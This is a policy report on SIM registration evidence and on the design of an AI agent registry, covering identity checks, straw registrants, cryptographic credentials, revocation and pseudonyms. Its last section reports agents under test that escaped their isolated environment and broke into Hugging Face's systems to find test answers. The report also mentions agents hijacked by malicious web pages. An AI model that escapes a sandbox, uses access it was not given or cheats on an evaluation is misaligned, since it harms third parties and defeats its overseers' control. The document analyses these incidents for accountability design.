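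The regulator's latest count, reported in Cuarto Poder's *Esperan registro de más de 12 millones de líneas*, was 107.8 million linked lines in early December, or 89.9% of those it expected. This percentage leaves out about 25 million lines that the regulator considers disused, including promotional and temporary cards. The linked lines make up about 75% of the 144 million numbers that existed in the third quarter of 2025, and 69% of the 157.1 million active lines that a consultancy estimated for mid-2026, according to Cuarto Poder's *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre* (2026). These totals don't show whether a dead line was a spare card or somebody's only phone.

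It is too early to say what the third register has done to crime, since the last deadlines have not yet passed.

### The Philippines and Tanzania

President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed the Philippine SIM Registration Act on 10 October 2022 and promised it would help police solve and deter crimes. In January 2024 the national police credited the law with a 42.9% fall in cybercrime, Manila Bulletin reported. But a police official quoted in the same article thought the country needed a comprehensive study.

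In a June 2026 household survey by the polling organisation Social Weather Stations, however, 8% of Filipino families reported that someone at home had been a victim of cybercrime in the previous six months, the highest share it had recorded. Newsbytes.PH's *Cybercrime victimization hits record 8% as lawmaker seeks easier reporting* (2026) reports that the share was 5.8% in March, and that street robbery, break-ins and other conventional crimes fell over the same period.

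The two figures measure different things. The police count only reported crimes, so a fall could mean fewer crimes or fewer victims who think reporting is worth the trouble. The survey includes victims who never went to the police, but its category also covers account hacking and cyberbullying, which may not involve a SIM. The law had been in force for more than three years by March 2026, so it can't explain a jump between March and June. The survey is good evidence that cybercrime remains common under registration, but it doesn't show how common it would have been without registration.

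Fraudsters also change their methods. *Inside SMS Spoofing* (Mateo, Macababbad and Amparo, 2026) describes Philippine text scams that now reach victims through equipment that needs no SIM card. Registration could have made ordinary scam texts rarer while the total number of scams stayed the same or grew.

Philippine police arrested 766 people for cyber offences between January and July 2026 and secured 81 convictions, according to Xinhua's *Philippine police arrest 766 cybercrime suspects* (2026), but these figures don't show how many of these cases the SIM register helped to solve. The police asked for a stricter law that would make the national ID the only accepted document, limit each person to five SIMs and ban passing cards on without paperwork. The government was also considering accepting fewer kinds of ID because people were falsifying their identities (Sampang, 2026, *DICT mulls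 fewer valid IDs for SIM registration*).

Tanzania went through a similar sequence earlier. When it piloted biometric registration, a government official said that people were exploiting a loophole in the existing "analogue" system to commit crimes, according to The Citizen's *Crime: Has simcard registration achieved objective?* ENACT (2020), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, found no empirical evidence that compulsory registration reduces crime or helps law enforcement. The Tanzanian regulator and police have defended the policy several times. The dispute seems to have relied more on assertion than on fraud figures from before and after the change, and without such figures neither side can say much about how well fingerprints work.

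All three countries responded to a disappointing register by making identity checks stricter. This could mean that governments keep investing in a policy that doesn't work. But it also means that much of the evidence against registration comes from registers that didn't establish who their users were, so a government with a good national ID system can fairly say that its own register would do better.

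### What "no empirical evidence" can and can't mean

The most quoted sentence in this debate is the GSMA's 2016 statement that there was "no empirical evidence" that mandatory registration directly leads to less crime. The trade body had written much the same in 2013, and its current policy position, *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, repeats it. The GSMA has an interest in this conclusion because its members pay for registration and lose customers because of it. Cerillion and Privacy International both quote the GSMA's statement, so they are less independent as sources than they appear.

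Some critics claim more than the GSMA did. Statewatch, for example, wrote that the evidence was clear and that registration has "no direct effect", which the GSMA had not shown. A lack of evidence for an effect counts against it only if someone has looked in a way that would probably have found it, and few people have.

A before-and-after comparison can easily miss a useful effect of registration. Suppose a country has 100 scams a year, and that number would have doubled over three years as more people started banking by phone. If registration prevents a tenth of them, the country ends up with 180 scams a year. Scams have risen by 80%, even though registration is preventing 20 a year. The comparison can also make registration look more effective than it is. If fraud was going to fall anyway, a law that came into force at its peak will appear to have caused the fall.

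The remedy is a comparison group, which shows what would have happened without the policy. Researchers could compare the change in crime in countries that introduced registration with the change over the same years in countries that had not yet introduced it. This removes the effect of worldwide trends, such as the growth of phone banking. It does not remove the effect of other changes in the adopting countries at the same time, and governments tend to adopt registration when they are worried about crime. Police forces also define cybercrime differently, and with some 157 mandates in place, few countries are left to compare with.

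The nearest thing to such a comparison measures prices, not crime. University of Cambridge researchers tracked the market in fake-account verifications, in which sellers use their own phone numbers to receive the codes that online platforms send to new users. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of a verification in the year to July 2025: $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules, and argue that SIM regulation could discourage online manipulation.

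Privacy International's list only partly supports this explanation. Japan and Australia have registration mandates and the United States and United Kingdom don't, which fits. But Russia has one too, and its verifications were the cheapest of the five. A mandate alone evidently doesn't make fake accounts expensive. The price of a SIM card or how a country enforces its rules may matter more. Russia later banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 the sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. This rule, aimed at the resale trade, may have achieved what registration had not, although the sellers kept offering numbers from other countries.

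Mexico's deadlines could, by accident, produce better evidence than any of this. They depend on the last digit of a phone number, which has nothing to do with whether its owner is a criminal. In October 2026, numbers ending in 1 had passed their deadline and numbers ending in 9 had not. If victims' complaints include the number that called them, analysts could compare extortion calls from the two groups before and after the first deadline. But criminals could switch to numbers with a later deadline, which would reduce calls from numbers ending in 1 without reducing the total, so analysts would also need to track the total.

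Most of this debate is about whether registration reduces crime, while the main argument for an agent registry is that it would help find whoever was responsible. Researchers could test this for phones by sampling solved and unsolved cases and counting how often the registered name led to the offender, how often it led to somebody else, and how often other records would have been enough. Such an audit can't measure deterrence, but it would show whether registration helps trace offenders. The Mexican assessment that preceded the 2012 repeal seems to be the closest anyone has come to doing one.

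### What registration has going for it

People who live under SIM registration may support it. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023) reports interviews with phone users in Kenya and Tanzania, including people whose SIM was registered to somebody else. Both groups overwhelmingly supported registration. They thought it made them safer, and one interviewee explained that if someone hijacks your number, you can find out the thief's name. Interviews can't show that users are right about this, but they do show that demand for names can come from the public as well as from the police. Potential victims of harmful agents might well feel the same way about agent registration.

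Registration also helps with mobile money, the phone-based accounts that many people use instead of a bank. Financial rules require providers to verify their customers' identities. An operator that has already done this for SIM registration can open an account without a second check, as operators in Pakistan could do using registration data. The GSMA also suggests that governments could pay welfare into these accounts. ENACT doubts registration's effect on crime but accepts that biometric registration may help with monitoring mobile money transactions.

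This kind of benefit might carry over to agents better than crime reduction. A verified registration could spare people from proving their identity again at every bank and shop where their agent opens an account, though this convenience would add to the pressure to register.

The GSMA considers verification against a national register the method least open to identity fraud, which supports the police demands in the Philippines. The claim is reasonable for forged documents and invented names, but checking a register may not stop fraud that uses a real person's name.

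### When the name is real and the person is wrong

Some straw registrants take money to register a card or agent that someone else controls, and others never learn that their names have been used. In August 2026, Philippine police arrested a 26-year-old man who was allegedly selling 400 pre-registered SIM cards, and their cybercrime unit said it often made such arrests (Sigales, 2026, *PNP studying possible amendments to SIM Registration Law*). The GSMA warns that mandatory registration can create an underground market by giving people a reason to pay for a card in someone else's name.

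Many straw registrants are just relatives of the user. The head of a household may buy everybody's phones, so the register lists all the numbers under one name. In the Kenyan and Tanzanian study, some participants thought registration pushed people into using other people's SIMs and put both sides at risk. The user depends on someone who could cut them off or take over the number, while the registered owner may have to explain calls they didn't make. Tanzania's law also had no provision for removing a SIM user from the register when the state issues a death certificate, according to ENACT, so a criminal could keep using a dead person's name.

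Biometric checks such as fingerprint scans can confirm who registers a SIM but not who will use it later, so countries add other rules. The United Arab Emirates allows ten SIMs per ID holder and punishes false registration with at least a year in prison, according to Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens*, while Pakistan and Burundi allow five or fewer. In October 2026 the Philippine regulator told operators to check people with unusually many SIMs more closely (Philstar.com, *Stricter validation ordered for multiple SIMs under one user*, 2026) and to verify or deactivate dubious registrations within 15 days (Romero, *NTC Orders Telcos to Purge Dubious SIMs in 15 Days*, 2026).

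Limits and reviews make it harder to sell registered SIM cards on a large scale. They do much less to stop someone from using a single card registered in a cousin's name. Heavy penalties might deter this, but courts would often impose them on a poor person who accepted a small payment to register a card, or on a mother who bought her son a phone.

The same would happen with agents. If the fraudster in the laptop case had registered the agent in a student's name, the shop could trace the order to the student and would then sue the student. Investigators would still have somebody to question, which may be useful. But a court would have to treat the registered name as a lead and not as proof, and a law that made the registrant automatically liable would fall mostly on the people who are easiest for fraudsters to use.

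### Cut off for want of a document

Registration excludes people who cannot prove who they are. The World Bank estimated in 2016 that 1.5 billion people had no official identity document, and Privacy International puts the figure at roughly a billion. The GSMA points out that even where documents exist, people may have to pay for one and travel to the nearest town to register. Privacy International says undocumented migrants can face a similar barrier.

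In 2020, during the pandemic, the operator Telenor lost 6.3 million subscriptions in Myanmar when it deactivated SIMs under a re-registration order. Many users have several SIMs, so not every deactivation left someone without a working phone, but a good number probably did. In 2017, the government of Bangladesh deliberately excluded Rohingya refugees by banning operators from selling them SIMs, citing security.

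Mexico slightly reduces the harm of suspending a line. A suspended line can still call emergency numbers and receive earthquake alerts, and its owner can restore it by registering. This is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't help people who can't register because they lack the required document. One interviewee in the East African study had lost their ID and could not use a photocopy to get a SIM.

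People who lack the accepted documents often register under someone else's name, so a stricter identity check can both exclude more people and create more straw registrants. A government can accept more kinds of documents, which lets more people register but makes false identities easier, or it can accept fewer, as the Philippines is considering. It can also offer a separate route, such as letting a charity vouch for a refugee, but then somebody has to decide which charities to trust.

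Some of the people who would benefit most from an agent probably couldn't register one. An asylum seeker, for example, could use an agent to fill in housing forms in a language they don't speak. If every agent had to be registered with a national ID, an asylum seeker who lacked one would have to give up the agent or ask an acquaintance to register it. The acquaintance would then control software with access to the asylum seeker's correspondence. A law that required registration only for large payments would let the asylum seeker use an agent for housing forms without registering it.

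### Leaked registers

Any register of names is also a target for hackers. On 31 August 2022, a hacker using the name Bjorka advertised 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records on an online forum, including national identity numbers, phone numbers and the names of mobile operators. Indonesia has fewer than 300 million people, so there were more than four records per resident, presumably because people change cards often and old entries stay on file.

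The victim of a leak can get a new phone number in an afternoon, but a new national identity number is much harder to get. If a leak contains both numbers, a stranger who knows somebody's phone number can look up the identity number, which banks and government offices may rely on. People can also use leaked details to make further false registrations, although a fingerprint check would make using them harder.

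A register can reach the wrong hands through the sale of a company, without any hacking. In July 2021, after the military coup in Myanmar, the Norwegian company Telenor agreed to sell its business there to M1 Group. The sale would reportedly transfer subscribers' personal data, including call records and locations, and civil-society groups feared that the buyer would pass it to the junta. Subscribers had given Telenor their ID details before the coup and had no say in who would hold them afterwards.

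The best protection is to store less data. The GSMA notes that a system that checks a buyer against a national register needs to store only the result, not a copy of the identity document. Mexico's rules for companies partly follow this approach. An operator records the company's name, tax number and phone number, the source it consulted and the outcome of the check, according to the law firm CCN (2026). An agent registry could likewise record that a bank verified the principal on a certain date, and leave the passport scan with the bank. This would make a leak less harmful, but it could still do some harm because the registry would need some link to a name. The registry could also delete entries for agents that have stopped running once the time for claims has passed, which would prevent a buildup of old records like Indonesia's.

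### One person, many agents

Someone has to buy each physical SIM card and put it into a device, but one person can start hundreds of agents in a day. If a registry verifies a person once and then lets them add as many agents as they like, one straw registrant can cover all of those agents.

*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how this kind of sharing changes the cost of fake identities. In its simplest model, a resource such as a verified phone number costs *K* and supports up to *m* identities, and each identity has a further cost *c* that can't be shared. If every identity needed its own resource, *g* identities would cost *g* × (*K* + *c*). With sharing, the attacker needs only *n* resources, where *n* is *g*/*m* rounded up, and the total is *n* × *K* + *g* × *c*. Anyone who ignores sharing can therefore overestimate the attacker's total cost by a factor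 of up to *m*.

In a registry, many agents can share one straw registrant. Suppose a straw registrant costs €50 and each agent adds €0.10. The table shows what 1,000 registered agents would cost under different limits on the number of agents per registrant. The prices are invented, and the row for 88 agents uses the average number per person on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

| Limit | Straw registrants needed | Total cost | Cost per agent |
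| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 agent per person | 1,000 | €50,100 | €50.10 |
| 5 agents per person | 200 | €10,100 | €10.10 |
| 88 agents per person | 12 | €700 | €0.70 |
| No limit | 1 | €150 | €0.15 |

Maleki and colleagues find smaller but still considerable effects in the real cases they examine. Using published prices for phone verification, they find that counting the full price for every account overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite an earlier study of Google accounts, in which 58% of abusive accounts were tied to phone numbers that supported five or more accounts. The Cambridge researchers found a similar pattern in the verification market, where a seller can use one SIM for hundreds of platforms and recover its cost on the popular ones.

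Maleki and colleagues recommend a cap on sharing, because it raises the attacker's costs without charging a person with a single identity any more. In the simplest version of their model, the attacker pays the full price only under a cap of one. Estonia's draft starts with that limit, allowing one agent per person. A looser cap would suit people who want several agents, but it would give the attacker back much of the saving. Five SIM cards are enough for nearly everybody, but nobody knows yet how many agents an ordinary person will need.

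A cap on the number of agents is also a good defence against bulk abuse but a weak one against a single serious fraud. Someone who wants 1,000 agents to write fake reviews worth a few cents each can't afford €50 per agent, or probably even €10. The laptop fraudster stands to gain €1,400 from one order and would hardly notice even the strictest rule in the table.

Registering many agents under one name is also a risk for criminals, which the table leaves out. If 1,000 agents are registered to one person, an investigator who catches one can find the other 999, and the registry can suspend them all together. To avoid this, an attacker would have to spread the agents over many names and pay for each. So a registry that flags unusual numbers, as the Philippine regulator wants operators to do, can make abuse more expensive without a hard cap. Only the registry can spot these numbers, though, because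 pairwise pseudonyms would stop a shop from seeing that the agents belong to the same person.

Companies need different treatment from individuals, because a delivery firm may have good reason to run 10,000 agents. Mexico makes a company register its phone lines in person through a legal representative, whose ID the operator checks. If an agent registry copied this rule, one verified person could register any number of agents for a company, and a strict cap on individuals would make shell companies more attractive to fraudsters. A registry could set a company's limit by its size or history, so that a week-old firm couldn't register 10,000 agents.

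### Checking once or checking every time

A registry could instead verify the principal again for every new agent. In Maleki and colleagues' terms, this raises *c*, the cost that nobody can share. If a straw registrant wanted €5 for each new face scan, 1,000 agents would cost €5,150 even without a cap, against €150 when the registry checks only once. A repeated check also confirms that the person knows about the new agent and still agrees to answer for it. This would protect victims of identity theft, since a thief with a copy of a passport can't easily pass the face scan.

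This would burden honest users as well. Even at one minute per check, about what Smart achieves for phones, the average Moltbook user would spend nearly an hour and a half registering 88 agents, and at the old speed of three minutes, more than four hours. The burden would be worse for users whose agents create their own helpers. The household agent that made seventeen copies of itself would have had to stop seventeen times and wait for its owner to look into a camera. The registry would also record when somebody started each agent, much as a list of running copies would.

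| | One check per person | One check per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willing straw registrant | Can cover many agents for one payment | Must cooperate each time |
| Stolen identity | One successful theft can cover many agents | The thief must pass every check |
| Honest user with many agents | Verifies once | Spends hours, or runs fewer agents |
| Short-lived helper agents | Can share the principal's registration | Must wait for a human |
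| Record of the user's habits | Need not show when each agent started | Shows when each agent started |

A registry could get most of the benefit of repeated checks with less effort by verifying a person thoroughly once, then asking them to approve each new long-lived agent from their phone, as people already approve card payments. Helper agents could run under the registration of the agent that created them. The registry could also let people see which agents are registered in their name, so that victims of identity theft can find out before the police contact them. A willing straw registrant would still approve any agent they were paid to approve, and no identity check at registration is likely to stop that.

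A fresh check makes more sense as part of the risk-graded approach the workshop discussed. A bank could ask the principal for a face scan the first time an agent tries to send €5,000. The straw registrant would then have to be available at the time of the fraud, perhaps months after selling their name, and would find it harder to deny knowing about it.

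## How an agent proves that it is registered

A shop can link an order to an entry in an agent registry only if the agent shows the shop a credential and proves that the credential is its own. The agent can prove this with a digital signature, which shows that it holds a secret key without revealing the key.

### Keys and signatures

The agent's software first generates a key pair, which consists of two long numbers: a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. To sign a message, the software uses the message and the private key to calculate a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even a single digit of the message has changed.

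Unlike a handwritten signature, a digital signature is different for every message, so a thief can't take it from one order and attach it to another. It proves only that the signer had the private key, so malware that copies the key can sign just as well as the real agent. A key pair is also anonymous until somebody confirms whose it is, and the registry does this.

If a registered agent ordered the laptop, the process might go like this:

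1. The agent generates a key pair and sends the public key to the registry in a signed request, which shows that it controls the matching private key.
2. The registry has already verified the principal. It signs a statement that a verified person is behind this public key. The signed statement is the credential, and it need not include a name.
3. When the agent wants to place the order, the shop sends it a random number that the shop has never used before. The agent signs the number together with the credential and sends both back.
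4. The shop checks the registry's signature, the agent's signature and whether the registry has revoked the credential.
5. The shop stores the proof with the order as its attribution record.

*AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for authenticating agents, describes much the same sequence of requesting, issuing, presenting and verifying a credential. The random number in step 3 is necessary because the credential isn't secret. Someone who recorded an earlier purchase could resend the credential, but could not sign the new number.

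The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe checks a person's face and identity once, then issues a credential for each new agent without repeating the check. This makes straw registration easier.

The shop also needs the registry's genuine public key, or a fraudster could invent a registry and vouch for their own agents. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a bank looking up a company in the state register before lending to it, instead of taking a visitor's word.

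*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, specifies that its registration credential shows only that a registrar accepted the registration. The agent might still be missing from the public directory or out of service. A valid credential also does not show that the agent is doing what its principal wants. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no current method can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or somebody has manipulated it. If a malicious web page hijacks an honest customer's agent, the agent will sign the fraudulent order with a valid key.

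### Showing only part of a credential

Someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals their name and address. Selective disclosure avoids this by letting an agent show some of the facts in a credential and hide the rest. If the credential contains the principal's country, the date of the identity check and a spending limit of €2,000, the agent can show the laptop shop only the limit, which is all the shop needs.

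In one common method, the registry adds a random number to each fact, converts the result into a short code called a hash, and signs the hashes. The agent then reveals the spending limit and its random number. The shop recalculates the hash and checks that it is among those the registry signed. The random numbers stop the shop from working out hidden facts, such as the country, by hashing each possible value in turn.

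A zero-knowledge proof reveals even less, because it shows that a statement is true without showing the data behind it. The agent could prove that its limit is at least €1,400 without revealing that the exact limit is €2,000. It could also prove that it has a valid signature from the registry without showing the signature. According to *AI Identity*, such proofs can stop services from linking an agent's separate visits.

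The hash method can't do this by itself, since the agent shows the same registry signature every time. He and colleagues identify this weakness in the two credential formats planned for the EU's digital identity wallet. An issuer that sees a transaction can recognise its own signature and link the transaction to the user. EU law prohibits issuers from tracking people this way without their permission, but the formats don't prevent it. A registry could give each agent a batch of single-use credentials with different signatures. This would stop shops from matching the signatures, but the registry would still recognise them all.

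### Withdrawing a registration

A registry can't take a credential back, because the agent may have kept a copy. Revocation works only if services check whether the credential is still valid. They could ask the registry each time, which gives them an up-to-date answer but reveals to the registry which services each agent is using. Or the registry could publish a list of revoked credentials for services to download, so that it doesn't learn which one a service is checking. If a service downloads the list once an hour, an agent that makes one request a second could make up to 3,600 requests with a revoked credential before the service finds out.

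The delay also depends on how often the service checks. In the Chinese system, revocation takes effect the next time a service verifies a request. A shop that checks only when an agent connects might let a revoked agent carry on until it disconnects.

Some systems have no revocation. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a way for agents to sign their requests to websites. An operator whose private key has been stolen can remove the matching public key from its published list, but websites may accept the stolen key until their saved copies of the list expire, which takes a day in the draft's example.

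Services also have to decide what to do when they can't reach the registry. Meunier and Major recommend keeping "unverified" separate from both "verified" and "invalid", and *OpenAgenet* makes a similar distinction. If a shop accepts unverified agents, an attacker has a reason to block its connection to the registry, but if it rejects them, it will turn away every registered agent during an outage. If registration were compulsory for payments, a registry failure could stop agents from paying for anything.

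The registry should also keep a history of each credential. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer et al., 2025) proposes recording whether an agent is active, retired or revoked, with dates and reasons. That registry is meant to help developers find and reuse agents, but dates are just as important for tracing. A court examining a purchase an agent made in March needs to know whether its credential was valid then, even if the registry revoked it in April.

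The Chinese registry can cut off all of a principal's agents at once without learning the principal's name. A shop cannot do this, because a customer whose agent it bans can link a new one and return. Central revocation is therefore useful against repeat offenders, but the same power makes it important who may order it.

### Session, request or message

A shop can ask for proof once per session, for each request or for each message. Suppose the buyer's agent connects to the laptop shop's sales agent. They exchange 30 messages about the warranty and delivery, and the buyer's agent makes five formal requests: to search, check stock, reserve a laptop, pay and track the parcel.

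| When the agent gives proof | Signed records | What an investigator can show | What remains uncertain | What the shop can prove about the customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once per session | 1 | The agent opened the session in which the order was placed | Whether somebody else took over the session | When the agent visited |
| For each request | 5 | The agent asked to pay for the laptop | What the agents had agreed beforehand | Each search and purchase |
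| For each message as well | 35 | The exact terms the agent agreed to | Whether the principal wanted them | The whole conversation |

The shop may keep all 35 records in its ordinary logs anyway. The agent's signatures make them convincing to outsiders, because the shop could invent an unsigned log but could not forge the signatures. This helps a court, but it also makes it harder for the customer to deny a leaked conversation.

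If an agent proves only once per session that it is registered, the shop typically gives it a temporary token to use until it disconnects. This saves computing time but, as Meunier and Major warn, anyone who steals the token can use it too.

Signing each request solves this problem only if the signature covers enough of the request. The minimum signature in Meunier and Major's draft covers the website's name but not the page or action. Anyone who obtains a request signed this way can reuse the signature for a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can sign more of the request, but they must add a hash of the body for the signature to cover it. The body is where an order form would normally put the product and delivery address.

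The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. That is reasonable for a search engine's crawler but not for a €1,400 laptop order. If the shop kept only the minimum signature, it could show that the holder of the key had signed something for its website that day, but not that the holder had ordered the laptop. A law that required signed requests would therefore have to specify what the signature covers.

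Some actions need less proof than others. Chan and colleagues think that linking individual mouse clicks to agents is probably infeasible, and ask whether it would be better to link groups of actions. In its Reason Reserve project, the Estonian Information System Authority distinguishes between reading information, performing an action and obtaining a person's approval or signature. A shop could similarly let agents browse without proof, ask for proof with each order and require signed terms for a large contract. In the laptop example, the shop would then keep one signed record, for the payment, instead of 35.

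### One agent at twenty services

If an agent uses the same identifier at 20 services, any two of them can match their records. A pharmacy and a life insurer, for example, could find out that they have a customer in common. There are 190 possible pairs among 20 services and 780 among 40. If all 20 services pooled their records, they could reconstruct much of the customer's week.

If an agent uses a different pseudonym with each of 20 services, none of the 190 pairs of services can match their records by identifier alone, though the registry can still connect all 20 pseudonyms to the principal. In the version that Hadfield and colleagues describe, a service can choose to ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that a pseudonym exists, or ask the registry for details such as what the principal has authorised.

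This only works if everything else the agent shows also differs between services. If it signs with the same key everywhere, services can match its public key instead. The agent needs either a separate key pair and credential for each service or zero-knowledge proofs that don't reveal a reusable number. Software can manage 20 key pairs without the user noticing, so the extra work falls mainly on the registry.

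China's system uses pairwise pseudonyms for people but not for agents. The agency that issues credentials knows each person by a reference number that no other service receives. The agent has a public address, similar to an email address, so that others can find it. He and colleagues acknowledge that all 190 pairs of services can match their records of the agent because this address is the same everywhere. They add that a shop that works out who is behind one agent doesn't automatically discover that person's other agents, because services don't see the reference number. The agency can link all of a person's agents, though it doesn't have the person's name.

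An agent's behaviour can also identify its principal, whatever identifiers it uses. One example, from He and colleagues, is an agent that books a household's appointments. If a laptop shop and a pharmacy both deliver to the same flat, they can match their records by address. A restaurant with a seven o'clock booking and a taxi firm with a 6:40 trip there might match theirs by time and place. Pseudonyms are therefore least effective for purchases that involve a delivery. They protect people better when an agent only asks questions, such as about an illness or a legal problem, and there is usually little reason to trace an agent in those cases.

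Pseudonyms also protect dishonest customers. A shop can't warn others about a fraudster whose agent has a different identifier at each shop. If every new agent gets a new pseudonym, the fraudster can also return to the same shop. A registry could prevent this by giving all of a person's agents the same pseudonym at any one shop. The shop would then recognise a customer it had banned, but shops still couldn't match their records with each other. However, honest customers could no longer keep their agents separate at any one shop.

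### Copies and helper agents

Copying an agent may also copy its private key. Suppose the household agent that made seventeen copies of itself had been registered, and all eighteen agents used the same key. If one of them broke into the defence contractor's network, its signature would lead to the owner but would not show which of the eighteen agents was responsible, because a signature shows only which key made it. Investigators would need other evidence, such as the provider's session logs.

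In the Chinese system, sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts, can share their parent's connection to the registry and its key, so an investigator can trace an action only to the whole group. This may be enough to find a defendant, since they all have the same principal. But the trace doesn't show which agent an attacker hijacked, and revoking the shared key would stop them all.

Alternatively, each helper can have its own key. The parent signs a statement giving the helper limited authority, such as permission to spend up to €50 before six o'clock. The shop checks the registry's signature on the parent's key, then the parent's signature on the helper's. Arbel and colleagues rely on similar limited permissions in their proposed AI-run companies. The owner wouldn't have to approve seventeen helpers individually, and a service could reject one without rejecting the rest. But the shop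 would see that the helpers have the same parent, and could learn how the household divides up its errands.

Forks and merges complicate this. A fork starts as a copy and then receives different instructions, so it needs a new key from the moment it separates. Otherwise, the records would seem to describe one agent doing two things at once. A merged agent might combine the memories of two agents with different principals, and the registry would need a rule about who answers for it. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that record an agent's ancestry and work whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Contacting a distant registry could take longer than 20 milliseconds, so the parent would probably have to vouch for an agent that short-lived.

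No signature scheme can force a copy of an agent to get a new key. A secure chip can prevent the private key from being exported, which stops a copy on another computer from signing with it. Several copies on the same computer could still use the chip to sign, however, so whether each copy has its own key depends largely on the agent's software following the rules.

Even separate signatures may not show who authorised whom. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent signs a request and sends it through a remote browser, which adds its own signature. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to future standards.

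### What current systems record

Several systems called agent registries are really directories. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five, including the "agent cards" of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. A company publishes a card on its website that describes what its agent can do, how to reach it and which login methods it accepts. The login itself happens separately. A card helps agents find one another, but it doesn't identify an agent's principal.

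The NANDA Index is a decentralised directory that adds signed statements called AgentFacts. According to Pautsch and colleagues, these describe an agent's capabilities and permissions. A shop can check that the statements are genuine, which makes them more reliable than an agent's own description. But the shop can know that an agent is able to compare laptops, or has permission to buy one, without knowing who the agent's principal is.

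Microsoft's Entra Agent ID connects agents to people, but only inside an organisation. Microsoft requires each agent identity to have at least one sponsor, which it describes as the person or group accountable for the agent. After a security incident, an employer can look up the agent and find out whom to call. The access tokens work only in the organisation's own directory, so they wouldn't help an outside shop.

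Agents in Microsoft Entra don't have their own credentials and instead use those of a "blueprint", a template for all agents of the same kind. Entra's records can distinguish the agents because each has its own ID, but anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials could probably impersonate several of them. The activity logs of Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's Microsoft data, list agents as ordinary applications or users. An administrator has to compare these logs with the sign-in logs to see which were agents.

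| System | What it records | Does it identify a principal? | What an outside shop can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2A agent cards | Skills, address and login methods | No | The agent's description |
| NANDA AgentFacts | Signed facts about capabilities and permissions | Not from those facts alone | Who vouched for the facts |
| Entra Agent ID | Agent ID, blueprint and sponsor | Yes, inside one organisation | Nothing through the organisation's tokens |
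| Draft web signatures | A web address and its public keys | No | That a key published there signed the request |
| China's system | The agent's key and address, linked to a verified person | Only through two agencies | That a verified person is behind the agent |
| Workshop proposal | Pairwise pseudonyms and an optional profile | Through the registry | As much as the transaction requires |

The web signatures come from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The group has adopted Meunier and Major's proposal, but the September 2026 version is still a draft. The proposal identifies a signer by the web address where the signer publishes its public keys. A valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, and an operator with a bad reputation can switch to another address. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a related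 draft, lets signers publish their identity and purpose, but signers supply this information themselves.

Meunier and Major recommend a separate key pair for each automated client, to help with attribution. They also warn that services could use a key tied to an individual to track that person, and they advise against long-lived identifiers where possible. These recommendations are in tension, and the draft isn't meant to provide the link to a principal that a mandatory registry would need.

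Even so, web signatures could help the laptop shop find out which provider to ask. If the provider signed its agents' requests, the shop's records would include the provider's web address. The provider could also put a random reference number in each signed request and privately record which customer it belonged to. The shop could then quote that number when it reported the fraud, but different shops couldn't link a customer's requests by comparing numbers, because each request would have a different one. This would work only if the provider kept honest records. It would also do little to protect the privacy of people who run their own agents, because the web address they sign with could become a fixed identifier for one person.

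## Unregistered agents and the harm a register would trace

A shop can check an agent's credential only if the agent has one and shows it, and someone planning a fraud has good reason to avoid both. Even when a harmful agent is registered, investigators may be able to find its principal without the registry, through the provider's customer records. A registry's value in tracing harm therefore depends on how many cases it would solve that nobody could solve without it. The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of that number.

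### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate the tests from the internet, but the agents got online and looked for the test answers on Hugging Face. They compromised parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

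Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model the agents used, or whether a provider hosted the model or the attacker had downloaded it.

OpenAI didn't know that it was responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later its monitoring raised an alert about the tests, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, *Now we have a timeline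 of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI announced its role the next day.

Finding the source therefore took seven days from the end of the attack. A registry could have saved most of that week if the agents had presented registry credentials, but they had no reason to. They used logins that Hugging Face's customers had accidentally exposed online, so the account names pointed to those customers. The law would also have had to cover agents inside a company's own test environment, and no government scheme proposed so far clearly does.

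Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server. If they could have looked up whose server it was, they might have reached OpenAI sooner. A list of providers' servers, with a contact for each company's security team, might have been enough. It would not have had to include any private person's name, because the responsible party was the provider.

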